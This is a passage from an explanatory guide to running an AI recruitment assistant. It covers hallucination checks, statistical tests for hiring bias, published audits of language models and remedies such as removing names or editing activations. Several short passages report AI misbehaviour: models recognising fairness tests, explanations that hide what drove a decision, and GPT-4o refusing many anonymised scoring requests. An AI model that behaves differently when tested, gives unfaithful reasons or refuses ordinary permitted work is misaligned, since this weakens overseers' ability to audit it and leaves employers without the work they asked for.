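| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
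| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score with the penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Its wrong answers must therefore have fallen from about 44% of questions to about 14%. The check removed roughly four errors for every right answer it lost. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

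The researchers then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule written into each question. Stating the rule alone raised GPT-5's penalised score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the agreement check raised it to 0.30. Accuracy no longer fell, partly because the procedure had changed so that the model picked the better of its two answers, instead of abstaining, when abstaining earned nothing. The small gains in accuracy therefore come from a different technique. But they support the researchers' argument that stating the rule removes the reason to reject the check, since the check now helped every model at every penalty they tried, including zero.

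The method needs three model calls instead of one, which roughly triples the cost of calling the model. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56.

This check misses errors that the model makes every time. If the search program fetches last year's handbook, both answers will give 28 days of leave and the check will pass them. The model also has to produce the second answer without seeing the first. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received their own earlier wrong answer as a hint, with no new evidence. When they committed to an answer, they repeated the old one in 84% of cases if the hint sounded tentative and 95% if it sounded confident.

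### Detectors that read the model's internal state

A model's internal calculations can show signs that a question has no answer, even when the model answers it anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten fairly small models just before each wrote its first word, and compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know".

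On average, this signal ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced the decision whether to answer to a small set of components, typically about 5% of each model. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and those in the later layers often counteracted this too weakly. A small program trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

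Such a detector adds little to running costs, since it needs no second answer. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service don't normally give. The employer would have to run an open model itself and hire someone who can build the detector. The detector would also check only for missing information, so it would probably not flag an answer based on an outdated handbook that seems to answer the question.

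### Checking each claim against a source

Another approach repairs an answer after the model has written it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) applied this to 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A program split each answer into single claims, and a language model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims below 50% were deleted, replaced with a sentence from the source, or rewritten.

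One answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both claims, while the rewrite kept the supported one. Replacement can fail badly, however. The program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a complaint about its menu.

The checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%. The program also edited 83.5% of the answers in which human annotators had found no faults. Three model judges agreed that deletion reduced unsupported content the most, but after deletion they still found some in 54%, 65% and 95% of the answers. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than these percentages, because the judges had also found more faults in the original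 answers than the human annotators had.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for the employer, whose assistant is usually right. The checker wrongly flagged about 27% of the supported claims. If only 1% of the assistant's claims were unsupported, about 3% of the flags would be correct, and automatically deleting flagged claims would ruin many good answers. Newer models than those in this experiment may check more accurately, but the employer would still do better to check only the claims that can cost money, such as amounts and entitlements, and to withhold a doubtful answer instead of editing it.

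Each claim needs its own check, and these answers contained almost nine claims on average. A false claim can also pass the check if the source is wrong.

### Fixed text for critical answers

For questions where a false answer is expensive, the model can select a prewritten answer instead of writing its own. The human resources department writes an answer on each critical subject, such as pay, benefits, visas and pensions, and gives it an owner and a review date. The model only chooses which answer fits the question, or none, and the program sends the chosen text unchanged.

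The model can then no longer invent a benefit, but it can choose the wrong text. An applicant who asks about childcare might receive the paragraph on parental leave, which is true but doesn't answer her question. The employer therefore has to test the model's choice of text the same way it tests answers. The texts can also go out of date, and they don't answer unusual questions well.

### Repairing the invented benefit

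In the hypothetical example, the recruiter finds that the handbook never mentions childcare. The search program retrieved a passage about support for working parents, and the model made up the rest. The error occurred because the handbook lacked the answer and the retrieved passage only partly addressed the question.

The employer first adds a sentence to the handbook saying that the company doesn't pay for childcare. This takes minutes, but it only helps with childcare, and the next applicant may ask about gym membership. The employer therefore also writes a complete list of benefits and has the assistant answer every question about money with approved text. If no text fits, the assistant says so and passes the question to a recruiter. An agreement check would work less well here, because the same misleading passage could lead the assistant to make the same false statement twice.

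We can estimate the gain from the earlier figures, where a program flagged a fifth of the 10,000 monthly questions as risky and these produced 180 of the 300 errors. Suppose approved text now answers 1,600 of the 2,000 risky questions, with the wrong text in 1% of cases, and recruiters answer the other 400. That leaves 16 errors among the risky questions and 120 among the rest. The 9,464 right answers earn €18,928 and the 136 errors cost €5,440. Keeping the texts current takes ten hours a month and costs €360, so the net value is €13,128, compared with €10,040 when recruiters checked the flagged answers.

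The result depends on the assistant choosing the right text. If it sent the wrong one more than about 5.6% of the time, it would be better to have recruiters check. The employer should rerun its full test before relying on the new figure, since changes to the prompt and the search can also break answers that used to be right.

### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Researchers disagree about whether any repair could eliminate the remaining errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a proof that every computable language model will hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompts. For any list of such models, one can construct a set of correct answers that each model fails to match at least once. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from limits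 on how models produce answers.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that a system that may abstain can avoid every error, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. A system that must always answer will sometimes be wrong, because no program can correctly answer yes or no to every question of the form "Will this computer program ever stop?" Similarly, a program that always finishes with an answer or an abstention cannot answer yes to every statement provable in ordinary arithmetic and no to every disprovable one. Imamura adds that how often real systems hallucinate cannot be inferred from these results.

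*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors can't be eliminated over infinitely many possible questions, but proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good data can make their probability arbitrarily small. The proof doesn't show that anyone can obtain such data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, although accuracy will never reach 100%. The Decoder reported the same research under a headline that drew the opposite conclusion, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*.

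Much of this disagreement is about whether a system has to answer every question. The impossibility proofs hold for a system that must. If the system may decline, they limit how much it can answer, not how truthful it can be. The proofs also concern infinite sets of questions, so they don't prevent a company from correctly listing the answer for each of its finite number of benefits. In practice, the obstacles are that applicants can phrase a question in endless ways and that the company's benefits change. An assistant that can send only approved text will never invent a childcare payment, but it may still send last year's text about leave.

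## Measuring bias

An assistant that sends only approved, truthful text can still give an applicant a lower score because of her name. Complaints won't reveal this, so the employer has to test for it.

To test an assistant for bias, the employer first has to name a specific decision or service, the groups to compare and the harm it fears. For example, it may fear that the assistant's scores lead recruiters to shortlist fewer applicants with Turkish names than with German ones. It then chooses a comparison, builds the test, calculates the difference and its uncertainty, and judges whether the job justifies the difference. It should settle the plan before it sees any results. Someone who compares 20 pairs of groups at the usual 5% threshold will find about one "significant" difference even if the assistant treats everyone alike.

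### Comparing real applicants

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the recruiters use the scores to shortlist 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 42 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the second group's is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the employer divides it by the typical size of a chance gap if both groups shared the overall rate of 25.5%:

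$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.21}{\sqrt{0.255 \times 0.745 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 2.1$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, so the gap is probably real. But its size is very uncertain; the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.99.

The ratio also doesn't explain the gap. The two groups may simply have applied for different jobs:

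| Vacancy | First group shortlisted | Second group shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 54 of 150 (36%) | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Office work | 6 of 50 (12%) | 15 of 125 (12%) |
| Both | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

Here the recruiters treat the groups identically for each vacancy, and the whole gap arises because more of the second group applied for the job that is harder to get.

Pooling results across vacancies can also hide a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million real applications to 1,746 positions. One supplier's software, which was not a language model, had screened them all by how applicants played online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about one in ten of the individual positions with enough data, the ratio for Black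 applicants was below 0.8, and chance could not easily explain the gap. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. An employer should therefore calculate the ratio for each vacancy, or for each type of vacancy if the numbers are small.

### What the four-fifths rule establishes

The figure of 0.8 comes from the United States. Under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how adverse impact law may apply to selection tools that use AI.

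The four-fifths rule flags cases for a closer look but does not settle whether there was discrimination. Under the guidelines, a difference that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that fails may not count if it is based on small numbers. If an employer shortlists 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 4 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more shortlisted applicant from the second group would raise it to 0.83. If the employer shortlists 3,000 of 10,000 from one group and 2,600 of 10,000 from the other, the ratio of 0.87 passes, although chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap.

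*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule can often flag fair procedures and pass unfair ones. If everyone in two groups of 200 had the same 30% chance of selection, one group's selection rate would still fall below four fifths of the other's about one time in seven.

The four-fifths rule may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. Those guidelines probably contain the rule. EU equality law, which applies to this employer, has no equivalent figure.

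### Changing only the name

A paired test gives the system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership. The employer takes 1,000 past applications, removes the personal details and has the assistant score each one twice, under names that suggest different ethnic origins. The employer counts an application as shortlisted if it scores at least 60.

Suppose the assistant shortlists 62 applications only under the first name and 38 only under the second. The other 900 get the same result under both names. The gap is (62 − 38)/1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the 100 changed decisions split more unevenly than tosses of a fair coin would:

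$$\chi^2 = \frac{(62-38)^2}{62+38} = 5.76$$

The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 0.02. (A common variant subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 5.29 and almost the same probability.) The true gap could plausibly be between 0.4 and 4.4 points. With half as many applications and the same proportions, the statistic would be 2.88 and the employer could not rule out chance. Adding more pairs takes little work, because no recruiter has to read them.

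Some of the 100 changed decisions may have nothing to do with the name, because some scores vary from run to run. To measure this noise, the employer should also submit each application twice under the same name. If 90 decisions change in that test, most of the 100 changes are noise, and only the uneven split points to bias. With more groups, noise is easier to mistake for bias. Among eight groups that the assistant treats alike, the gap between the highest and lowest result is on average about two and a half times the gap between two such groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make decisions, warns against comparing such figures without a correction.

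A test with only two names also can't establish bias against a group. Names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as ethnic origin, so a low score for one name may have little to do with the group. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 full names for each group, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés. The employer should likewise spread its 1,000 applications over many names.

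### Why the employer needs both tests

The paired test shows whether the name itself changes the decision, while the impact ratio shows how the whole procedure turns out for actual applicants. In the earlier example of an assistant that deducts points for career breaks, the paired test finds no bias, because putting a man's name on a woman's application leaves the career break in place. Women may still lose far more points than men among actual applicants.

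The four-fifths rule can also fail to flag an assistant whose decisions change with the applicant's name. If the assistant shortlisted 200 of the 1,000 test applications under both names, the selection rates would be 26.2% and 23.8%, and the impact ratio would be 0.91, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. If the applicants with the disadvantaged names were better qualified, their selection rate among real applications could even be higher than the other group's.

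The job's requirements may justify a gap among real applicants, but not one in the paired test, where the applications are the same. The employer therefore has to find the criterion behind a gap among real applicants. Under the EEOC guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that the scores predict important parts of job performance. If another procedure serves about equally well and has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. So the employer could rescore past applications without the deduction for career breaks. If the new scores predict the later performance of the people it hired as well as the old scores did, the employer has little reason to keep the deduction. However, this check can't show how the people it rejected would have performed.

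### Hiring audits that disagree

Economists developed the paired test by sending fictitious applications to real employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (recounted in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Researchers have since applied the method to language models. In an early example from 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match résumés to jobs. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases.

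Later audits have produced conflicting results even about which group benefits. Gao and colleagues changed only names, as did Vohra and Ravikiran in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Keita and colleagues varied names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words together.

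| Audit | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 Black–White pairs each, yes or no to a phone interview | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) favoured White names by 2.1 points; later models favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points or showed no clear gap |
| Karvonen and Marks | Leading and open models of 2024–25, with company details and strict selection | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
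| Keita and colleagues | Five mostly older models, 2,484 résumés in 12 versions, salary estimates | Male versions 1.0–2.8% higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models of 2026, 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage | No gap survived correction for the number of comparisons |

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. The researchers suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias, then moved the models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't test what caused the change.

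The prompt matters at least as much. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and this instruction worked when the prompts were simple. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6–9 points. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers suspected that remarks about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it persisted after they deleted those remarks.

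The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender was changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter therefore can't rule out that a candidate's name affected a low score by reading the assistant's reasons for it.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results are more reassuring about current models. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points. To check that their test could detect bias, they added artificial disadvantages to some of the rankings, and they recovered the large ones well, though not the smallest. But they used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so their audit doesn't rule out the kind of gap that Karvonen and Marks produced by including company details.

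They also found that a candidate gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking by being listed first. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race in the same rankings, though there wasn't enough data to establish that it was reliably larger. An employer whose assistant ranks applications in batches should shuffle the applications and rank them more than once.

The wording of a job advert can affect which candidates a model favours. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models gave non-White candidates an advantage when the advert used inclusive language and a disadvantage when it stressed cultural fit. Opposite gaps like these may cancel out when averaged over many jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), an experiment with 35,280 AI-written résumés for 98 occupations found that the average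 gender gap in screening scores was near zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

These tests are still needed when names are removed from applications. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers, and the models tended to rank eight groups in a similar order. The models agreed more when they compared candidates directly than when they scored them one at a time. This agreement suggests that switching suppliers may not reduce the bias, though it doesn't show how large the bias is.

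A test before launch can also miss bias that develops later. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, describes an experiment in which language models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then learned whether each hire had succeeded. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, but the models formed biases about the groups from the feedback. The employer would run this risk if it gave the assistant a record of which earlier hires had succeeded.

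The employer cannot reliably predict from these audits which group its assistant will favour, if any. As with false statements, it has to test the complete application, including the job adverts, and retest after any change.

### Why multiple-choice tests can miss bias

Many public bias benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. A typical question might describe an argument between a nurse and an engineer, ask who became emotional, and offer the answers "the nurse", "the engineer" and "not enough information". A model that always picks the last answer gets a perfect score. It may still describe women as "supportive" when it writes summaries, because that task includes no question about stereotypes and no obviously safe option.

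Research on other tasks supports this concern. A 2025 study cited by Keita and colleagues compared three tasks and found negligible bias in benchmark answers and the most bias in salary negotiation advice. Another study they cite found that models that pass explicit bias tests still apply stereotypes when comparing two candidates. Raza and colleagues found that evaluations of generative AI are mostly static and limited to single tasks, so a good result may not carry over to a different use.

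Models also recognise many tests. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same profile under four names and asked what the request was for, and 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. Only 2% mentioned such a test when the profiles differed in quality, as real applications do. The models ranked all the identical profiles equally, so a test with four copies of one résumé can't reveal a preference. The employer should therefore mix its test applications with others of varying quality. The equal rankings don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also ranked profiles equally when only a hobby differed.

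A poor benchmark result is a good reason to avoid a model, but doing well on a benchmark is not enough to approve one for scoring applicants.

### Tests of open-ended text

The assistant's summaries and chat answers have no scores to compare, so the employer must first choose features of the text to count. It could generate two summaries of each of 500 applications, each under a different name, and count the words, the qualifications mentioned, the expressions of doubt and the adjectives for competence or warmth. It could also ask the chat assistant the same questions in English and Polish and count the procedural steps each answer explains. If an applicant asks what salary to request, the answer contains a number that the employer can compare directly.

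Bias in models' advice is worth measuring because small differences can cost people money. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit that used 42 prompt templates. In that audit, models gave less favourable advice for names associated with racial minorities and women, and the least favourable for names associated with Black women.

The employer should check whether the words came from the application before blaming the model for a difference in tone. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, models used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness in recommendations for the female versions. But the researchers had put such words into those versions, and the difference shrank sharply when they excluded those words. A model is stereotyping if it adds "supportive" only under a woman's name, but summarising faithfully if the applicant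 described herself that way.

Counting words misses a lot, such as faint praise. A person or a model can instead judge which of the two summaries is more favourable, with the names removed and the order randomised. If the judge prefers the summary written under the first name in 280 of 500 pairs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A model judge that can see the names may also be biased. Suppose it gives the summaries an average of 7.4 points out of 10 under the first name and 7.1 under the second. The employer then swaps the names without changing the rest of the text. If the same summaries score 0.2 points lower under the second name, the judge accounts for 0.2 of the original 0.3-point gap and the assistant for the other 0.1.

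Removing names helps, but it doesn't fully blind the judge. Bot Mutiny reports an experiment in which a program could still identify the intended gender of 81% of the AI-written résumés after researchers had removed direct references to gender. A judge can also share the assistant's stereotypes. If both treat "decisive" as natural for men and "supportive" as natural for women, the judge may find nothing wrong with either summary. The employer should therefore ask people from the groups concerned to read a sample, and tell them exactly what to look for, such as achievements that appear in only one of the two summaries.

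### Political slant

Political slant is harder to measure than unequal scores because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

One standard of neutrality is symmetry, which means a model should put the same effort into an essay for a higher minimum wage as into one against it. Another is the midpoint of public opinion, but this varies by country and year. A third is to follow the evidence even where it favours one party, which works only as long as people accept the same experts. A model could also decline to take sides, but doing so on a well-established fact helps people who deny that fact.

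These standards conflict. An answer that treats human-caused climate change as established follows the evidence, but critics could call it slanted in a country where the parties disagree about it. Symmetry is the most practical standard for essays and arguments because a tester can check it without deciding who is right. It works poorly for factual questions, where giving both sides equal space can mislead the reader.

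A paired test of political symmetry is also harder to interpret than one that changes only a name. The two essay requests differ in content, and one essay may be better because that side has stronger arguments. Refusals, length and unrequested warnings are easier to compare than quality. A judge who shares the model's slant may see a one-sided essay as balanced, so the tester should use judges with different political views and publish their ratings separately.

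Most of this dispute doesn't matter for the recruitment assistant. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier research that found hiring bias based on political affiliation. The employer can test for it by replacing volunteer work for one party with the same work for another. The score should stay the same unless the employer is a political party.

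## Reducing bias

Suppose the paired test shows that the recruitment assistant shortlists more applications under German names than under Turkish ones. The employer can change the model's input, the model, or how it uses the model's scores. The employer should set some test applications aside for a final check, because a remedy looks more effective than it is when tested on the applications used to design it.

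### Removing names and other signs

The simplest remedy is to delete the applicant's name before the model reads the application. An ordinary program can do this and reattach the name afterwards.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in Japanese. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 and gave those with female names about 0.16 points more on average. When a privacy filter replaced every name with a placeholder, the gap almost vanished.

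Once the filter removed the names, the gap between the male and female versions had to vanish because the two versions were identical. The experiment is good evidence that the name caused the gap, but real applications contain other clues to gender. As a side effect of the filter, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests without names. An employer who encounters such refusals could try giving every applicant the same invented name.

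In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, models inferred candidates' ethnicity and gender from résumés that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but it inferred gender mostly from activities and hobbies.

The employer loses little by deleting hobbies. Deleting languages is harder to justify, because a nurse who speaks Turkish may be especially useful to some patients. The employer could show the model an applicant's languages only when the job advert asks for one. But universities, former employers and career breaks are clues too, and deleting them all would leave the model little to score.

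### Instructions against discrimination

Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes almost no effort. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that chance could easily explain. Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no clear gap before, favoured women with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

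*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found two prompt-based remedies ineffective. Most of the models tested rated women as more qualified than men but recommended lower pay for them. An instruction to treat women more favorably would therefore have worsened the bias in the qualification ratings.

Asking for reasons is no more dependable. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups, though some models improved and others got worse. Worked examples look more promising. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), which studied decision programs written by models, showing the models examples of sound reasoning reduced bias for every personal attribute. Restricting which attributes the programs could use was not enough. The employer could add a few worked examples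 of scoring to its prompt, but it would have to check that the model doesn't copy irrelevant details from them.

### Changing the training

A developer can add training examples in which the same career appears under many names, or reward answers that don't depend on a person's group. But training can also create bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) examined 29 models and found that a candidate's race, gender or disability had little effect on models with only pretraining, but far more on those further trained to follow human preferences. The further-trained models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The study traces this uneven effect partly to how unequally the training data represent the groups.

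This fits the reversal that Gao and colleagues found between models from 2023 and later ones. They consider a preference for either group a failure of equal treatment. One of the newest models they tested showed no clear gap, so developers can apparently avoid such a preference. But a developer who corrects for race and gender may overlook disability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

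An employer that rents a model can only choose between models that others have trained. If it trains an open model itself, it shouldn't simply use its recruiters' past decisions as examples, because the model would learn their prejudices too.

### Editing the model's internal representation of a group

When a model reads an application, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that varies with race or gender and neutralised it.

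They first averaged the activations for texts about White candidates and for texts about Black candidates. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$. The midpoint between the two groups along that direction is $b$. The edit then moves every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction. If the groups' average positions were 1 and 3, the edit would move an applicant at 3.2 to 2 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text.

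They compared this with four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. As with the commercial models, the instructions worked in short prompts, keeping the racial gap in interview rates at about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. Adding details about Meta again brought the bias back, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The internal edit kept gaps typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when a candidate's university was the only clue to race, although the researchers had derived the direction from a separate, artificial set of texts.

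The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers tested only two races and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. This method, like a detector that reads a model's internal state, works only if the employer runs an open model itself.

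Hoffstedde and colleagues' results support the finding that instructions are unreliable. The case for internal edits is more disputed. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found that an edit can seem to reduce bias by making the model answer less often. They used BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. For questions without enough information to answer, its score is

$$\text{score} = \text{share answered} \times (2 \times \text{share of those answers that fit the stereotype} - 1)$$

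Suppose a model answers 90% of these questions and 70% of its answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. If an edit makes it answer only 45% of the questions, the score halves to 0.18, even though 70% of its answers still fit the stereotype. In the actual experiment, the edit also affected questions that did contain the answer, changing about a fifth of 1,500 answers to "unknown".

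In one model, a one-line prompt reduced the share of answers that fitted age stereotypes from 51.5% to 46.1%, while editing the model raised it to 55.2%. On a small Llama model, however, edits reduced the preference for stereotyped answers without making the model answer much less often.

This criticism probably doesn't explain Karvonen and Marks' result. Their models had to decide yes or no, and where there had been no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. But an employer that edits a model should check how often it declines to score, as well as the gap between groups.

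It is also hard to remove all information about a group from a model. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, explain that after a linear edit, a program that detects more complex patterns can still recover the attribute. Their method removes more, but no method can fully erase an attribute without losing other information that is statistically linked to it. For example, if most applicants who speak Turkish have Turkish origins, erasing origin also erases some information about who speaks Turkish. *CogBias* (2026) found that social biases were harder to detect in activations than other kinds of bias, and that the patterns differed between models.

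A model can also treat groups equally while representing them differently internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, and it approved 27.3% under White names and 27.1% under Black names. When they shifted the activations for approved White applicants far enough towards the pattern for Black names, nearly all the approvals became refusals. This suggests that the equal results depend on the model not using information it still encodes, which is another reason to retest after every change. It doesn't show discrimination in ordinary use, because the shift was artificial.

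Edits are even riskier for written text. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to counter the sentence "Boys are careless". After the edit, it wrote that people of all genders lack awareness and responsibility. In the assistant's summaries, such an error would be worse than an unequal choice of adjectives.

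### Scoring fixed criteria separately

The employer can also have the model check one criterion at a time, such as experience in intensive care, instead of judging the applicant overall. The model would read only the passage about that criterion, and a program would then add up the points using fixed weights. Each request contains fewer clues to the applicant's group, and a recruiter can trace a low score to a specific criterion.

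Giving the model a list of criteria isn't enough to prevent bias if it sees the whole application at once. Hoffstedde and colleagues asked for four scores in a single request, and female names still gained 0.14 points on fit with Japanese workplace culture. Separate requests for each criterion may reduce the bias, but the researchers didn't test them. Scoring eight criteria this way would also take eight requests per application, and a criterion as vague as "cultural fit" will cause problems however the employer asks about it.

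How the employer uses the scores also matters. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, all versions of a résumé were equally qualified, so they should have tied for the top score, but on average a group had a top-scoring version for only about 30% of jobs. If only the top scorers get interviews, a single point can decide who is invited. Interviewing everyone who reaches a pass mark reduces the problem, except for applicants who score close to that mark.

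### Why fairness measures conflict

All these remedies aim to treat equally qualified applicants alike. Even if they succeed, the results can look unfair by another measure.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a nursing job, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. The assistant makes errors at the same rate in both groups, shortlisting 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. The last column shows what might happen if the employer lowered the pass mark for the second group until both groups had the same selection rate.

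| | First group | Second group, same pass mark | Second group, lower pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| Qualified share of the shortlist | 86% | 63% | 48% |

If both groups have the same pass mark, the error rates are equal but the impact ratio is only 0.68. Lowering the second group's pass mark makes the selection rates equal, but an unqualified applicant from that group is then twice as likely to get an interview as one from the first.

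No cleverer pass mark can avoid this. If a share $p$ of a group is qualified, and the assistant shortlists a share $t$ of the qualified and $f$ of the unqualified, the selection rate is $pt + (1-p)f$. When both groups have the same $t$ and $f$, their selection rates differ by

$$(p_1 - p_2)(t - f)$$

Here the difference is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. It is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the score is uninformative ($t = f$). Perfect scoring would widen the gap to 30 points, with selection rates of 60% and 30%.

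The last row of the table shows another conflict. With equal error rates, a shortlisted applicant from the second group is less likely to be qualified than one from the first, so recruiters may come to trust the second group's scores less. Perfect scoring would remove this conflict, because everyone on the shortlist would be qualified.

The employer's management should decide which measure to prefer, because it answers for the employer's hiring. It can't derive the choice from mathematics, and a developer shouldn't make the choice by setting a default in the software. Management should first hear from lawyers, the works council and people from the groups concerned. It should also write down its reasons before it learns which measure the assistant passes.

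The choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates depends largely on how far the employer can trust its definition of "qualified". If the word means holding a nursing licence, equal error rates are a sensible aim, and the employer can respond to unequal selection rates by advertising where more licensed nurses from the second group will see the job. If it means "resembles people we hired before", equal error rates may preserve old prejudices, and the selection rates deserve more weight. The employer should also consider that a qualified applicant who never gets an interview usually loses more than the employer does by interviewing someone unsuitable.

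### Adjusting scores by group

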